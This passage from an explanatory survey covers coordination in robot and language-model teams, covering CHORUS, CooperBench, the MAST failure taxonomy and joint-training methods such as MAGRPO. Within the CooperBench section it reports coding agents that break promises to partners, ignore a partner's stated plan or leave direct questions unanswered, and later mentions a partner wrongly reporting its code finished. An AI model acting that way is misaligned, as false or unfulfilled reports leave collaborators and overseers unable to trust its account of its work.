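CHORUS starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model had already learned from large amounts of robot data, but none from teams of robots. Doshi and colleagues trained it further on 25 to 45 demonstrations of each team task. Each robot then runs its own copy, which receives only that robot's observations and a prompt naming the robot it controls. The robots exchange no messages. In the two-robot tasks, they lift a laundry basket by its two handles, hand over a book, or pull out a tape measure together.

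One person steered both robots in these demonstrations, with a phone in each hand. The operator could see more than either robot, which can make plain copying fail. To avoid this, the researchers demonstrated only strategies in which at least one of each robot's own cameras showed the relevant teammate and workspace throughout. CHORUS therefore provides evidence that copying works when the robots can see what the operator's choices depend on, but little evidence about tasks where they can't.

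The researchers compared CHORUS with a single policy that received both robots' views and controlled both robots. In the book handover, CHORUS had a success rate of 83% and the central policy 61%. Each rate comes from 18 trials, with half credit for a partial success, so the gap amounts to 15 successes against 11 and could be due to chance. However, the researchers tried two versions of the central policy, and both scored 61%. On the other two tasks, CHORUS did at least as well as the central policy.

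In principle, the central policy's best achievable performance can't be worse, because it could ignore the additional cameras. Doshi and colleagues attribute its lower scores to the pretrained model, which had learned to process up to four images from one robot (front, back, base and wrist views). The central policy had to fill the same four slots with images from two robots. Its input was also larger, and if one robot fell slightly behind the other, the combined images no longer matched anything in the demonstrations. If this explanation is right, the network had trouble learning from the extra information, and a model pretrained on teams might make better use of it.

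One task with three robots did split the information. One robot opens a door, and the other two carry a basket through it. One carrier has no rear camera, so it can't see when the first robot has moved out of the way and has to infer this from the other carrier's movements. The team succeeded in nine of ten trials. Unlike the tiger agents, these robots can learn what a teammate has seen by watching what it does.

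### When a teammate moves somewhere new

Doshi and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each robot, starting from the same pretrained model. In ordinary conditions, these policies did about as well as the shared one. The researchers then made the robot holding the book shift to the left or right while the other robot tried to take it. The handover succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with the shared policy and 9 of 20 with the separate policies. If the two approaches were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time.

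The robots with separate policies usually failed by reaching for the place where the book had been in the demonstrations. Their cameras showed the teammate, so split information can't explain the mistake. It fits the fourth explanation, because the robot had learned a position rather than how to follow its teammate, and the fifth, because the mistake appeared only when conditions changed. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the shared network learned to anticipate a teammate's actions because it trained on both robots' views. But that network also trained on twice as many recordings, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

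Robots trained without the pretrained model had a success rate 64 percentage points lower than CHORUS on average. In the laundry basket task, one robot often gripped its handle and moved off before the other had a grip, and the basket slipped. The robots failed to coordinate even though the information they needed was in view. The failure therefore comes from what they learned from a few dozen demonstrations, not from a limit on what local policies could do.

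Delay matters too, because each robot carries out a series of movements before it uses a new observation. A series lasted three seconds in the basket task and 1.3 seconds in the others, and during that time the robot can't respond if its partner slips. The robots can tolerate small differences in timing, but Doshi and colleagues warn that large delays would put them out of step. They also think that tasks requiring two grippers to open at exactly the same moment need central control. They did not vary the delay or add sensor noise, so their results support the fifth explanation when a teammate is displaced but don't test it when sensors are faulty.

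### Coding agents that have never trained together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language-model agents on 652 programming tasks. Both agents start with the same code, and each receives a description of a different new feature. An agent can't see its partner's description or edits, but the two can exchange messages at any time, and every message arrives. When both finish, the software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers had checked that the features could work together, although their own separate solutions conflicted in 77% of tasks.

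The leading models in the study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2, all date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent that wrote both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this fall is unavoidable if each agent adds another feature that has to work. But if the features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have fallen only to 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

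This resembles the first explanation, since each agent knows only half of the assignment. But the agents could have shared everything they knew, and banning messages made no significant difference to their success. Messages did reduce conflicting edits. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for other pairs. In one failed attempt, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

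Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by hand and found three main causes:

- In 42%, an agent had clearly explained its work, but its partner carried on as if that work would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent did not answer a direct question.

An unanswered question resembles a missing report in the tiger game, because one agent lacks information that the other could supply. A broken promise is more like a corrupted message, because the partner builds on code that isn't there. The unanswered question doesn't support the second explanation, which concerns training with a state that the agents won't see. Nobody had trained these agents as a team, so they couldn't have been misled by a shared critic or learned the wrong lesson from an exploring teammate.

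The largest group differs further from the tiger game because the agent had already received its partner's plan. The plan was in its local history, and better use of that history could have prevented the failure. Incompatible conventions from separate training runs are also an unlikely cause, because both agents in a pair ran the same model.

Khatua and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a cause closer to the fifth explanation. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent on a coding team can't inspect its partner's copy of the code, so it has to rely on what the partner reports.

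### How many team failures are coordination failures

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and co-authors published in 2025, covers a wider range of language-model teams. It divides their failures into 14 kinds. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the following shares for its three broad groups:

| Source of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The specification of the task or the agents' roles | 41.8% |
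| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% |
| Checking of the results | 21.3% |

These percentages are shares of the failures the researchers found, not of all attempts. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the dataset as 150 tasks on five software frameworks, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes it as more than 1,600 recorded runs on seven. The dataset probably grew between versions, and the percentages may not apply to the larger one. The first version appeared in March 2025, before GPT-5.

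Only the middle group is close to miscoordination, and even that group includes conflicting objectives, which a Dec-POMDP rules out. If a developer gives two agents vague job descriptions, or an agent fails to check its own work, the team may fail without any coordination problem. MAST is useful for finding faults in deployed systems, but its total failure count doesn't measure how much reward teams lose through miscoordination.

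### What joint training changes

A smaller group of researchers trains language models as a team. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as a Dec-POMDP in which each observation is a prompt and each action is a whole written response. Their method, multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO), doesn't use a critic. The team produces several joint solutions to the same task, and the learning signal for each solution is

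A = its reward − the average reward of the group.

If A is positive, every agent becomes more likely to write its part of that solution again. All agents receive the same A, so the third explanation could apply here. Suppose one agent writes a correct helper function, but its partner makes a mistake in the main function that calls it. If the solution earns 0 and the group average is 0.5, both agents receive −0.5. Over many samples, the first agent may still learn to write the correct helper, but the climbing game shows that averaging over a partner's mistakes can also favour the wrong action.

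In the main coding test, two 3-billion-parameter models wrote a helper and a main function without exchanging messages. On problems chosen because they could be divided, the untrained pair passed 40% of the tests. A round of discussion raised this only to 42%, while joint training raised it to 71%. A single 7-billion-parameter model passed 63%. On a standard set that included problems with no sensible division, the trained pair passed 62% and the single model 65%.

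The training clearly helped the two functions fit together. But both agents received the same problem, so the main thing hidden from each was what its partner was writing. They could learn a convention for dividing the work without inferring anything about the world. The agent writing the main function often settled on a cautious role, such as adding a backup in case the helper failed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training examples that require cooperation. This caution also resembles relative overgeneralisation, because a backup is useful whatever the partner writes, but the experiment can't distinguish the two causes.

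### Training against a model that sees the whole task

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the information gap. Its agents learn from comparisons between their own solutions and those of another system, the comparator. A fixed scoring rule picks the better solution in each pair, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agents train on the reward model's scores. The comparator can be a team whose members also work separately, or one larger model that writes the whole solution.

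| Task | No training | Comparator of separate agents, same size | Comparator of separate agents, twice the size | Comparator that sees the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 22.9 | 86.3 | 66.9 | 56.4 |
| Coding | 50.0 | 61.0 | 48.8 | 20.3 |
| Function calls | 12.8 | 22.7 | 18.8 | 14.9 |
| Travel plans | 66.2 | 70.5 | 56.4 | 62.4 |

The values are quality scores for summaries and success rates in per cent for the other tasks. In coding, agents trained against the comparator with the full view did much worse than untrained agents. Part of this decline came from the comparator's size, which was about that of the two agents combined. Enlarging the comparator lowered the pass rate by 12 points, and giving it the full view lowered the rate by another 28.

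On travel plans, the full view did not add to the damage. With another method, which trains the agents directly on the comparisons, coding was the only task where the full view was clearly worse than greater size alone. The coding results therefore most strongly support the researchers' explanation that there is a gap between what the comparator and the agents can do.

In coding, a central model can write a helper function and then a main function to match it, whereas two separate agents have to write both at once. Even here, the problem is closer to that of the earlier students, who copied a teacher's separate actions but lost the connection between them, than to the problem of a critic that knows where the tiger is.

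*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* introduced one version with a central critic and another with a separate critic for each agent. When the reward came directly from the scoring rule, the central version passed 75% of the coding tests and the separate version passed 59%. The central critic uses the agents' joint history rather than a hidden state, so it avoids the bias of state-only critics. Accurate critics of either kind give the same average update, so the central version probably did better because its critic was easier to learn.

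Errors in the reward changed the ranking. When the agents trained on the learned reward model instead, the central critic's pass rate fell to 47%, while MAGRPO's fell from 71% to 61%. Liu and colleagues explain that critics trained on an inaccurate reward add errors of their own. This fits the third explanation, that noise misleads learners, although here the noise came from the reward model rather than the agents' surroundings.

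### Tests with hidden information

Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, train language models on tasks with a more restricted view. In one Minecraft task, two agents start on opposite sides of a damaged bridge and must repair it. Each sees only its own surroundings and the messages it receives. A small recurrent network summarises this information for the language model. During training, the network also learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions, using correct answers taken from the simulator afterwards.

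The critic receives the agents' summaries instead of the true state, so the method uses hidden information to teach the agents what to infer, not to judge their actions as if they already knew it. Chen and colleagues report that the method outperformed ordinary actor-critic training, especially on tasks with several turns, and that both kinds of prediction helped. This supports the idea that agents need to learn beliefs about their partners as well as the world. It doesn't show that the second explanation accounts for the baseline's lower performance, because the baseline already used a joint-history critic.

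*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) also gives each agent private observations. It uses a shared group-relative signal like MAGRPO's rather than a central critic, which it describes as compute-intensive and unstable for language models.

*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that work on multi-agent versions of group-relative training rarely addresses robustness, but its own remedy is meant to stabilise training. A team that trains smoothly may still fail during execution if a message disappears or a partner wrongly reports that its code is finished. Researchers could measure this by removing or altering a fixed share of messages after training, while keeping the models and tasks the same.
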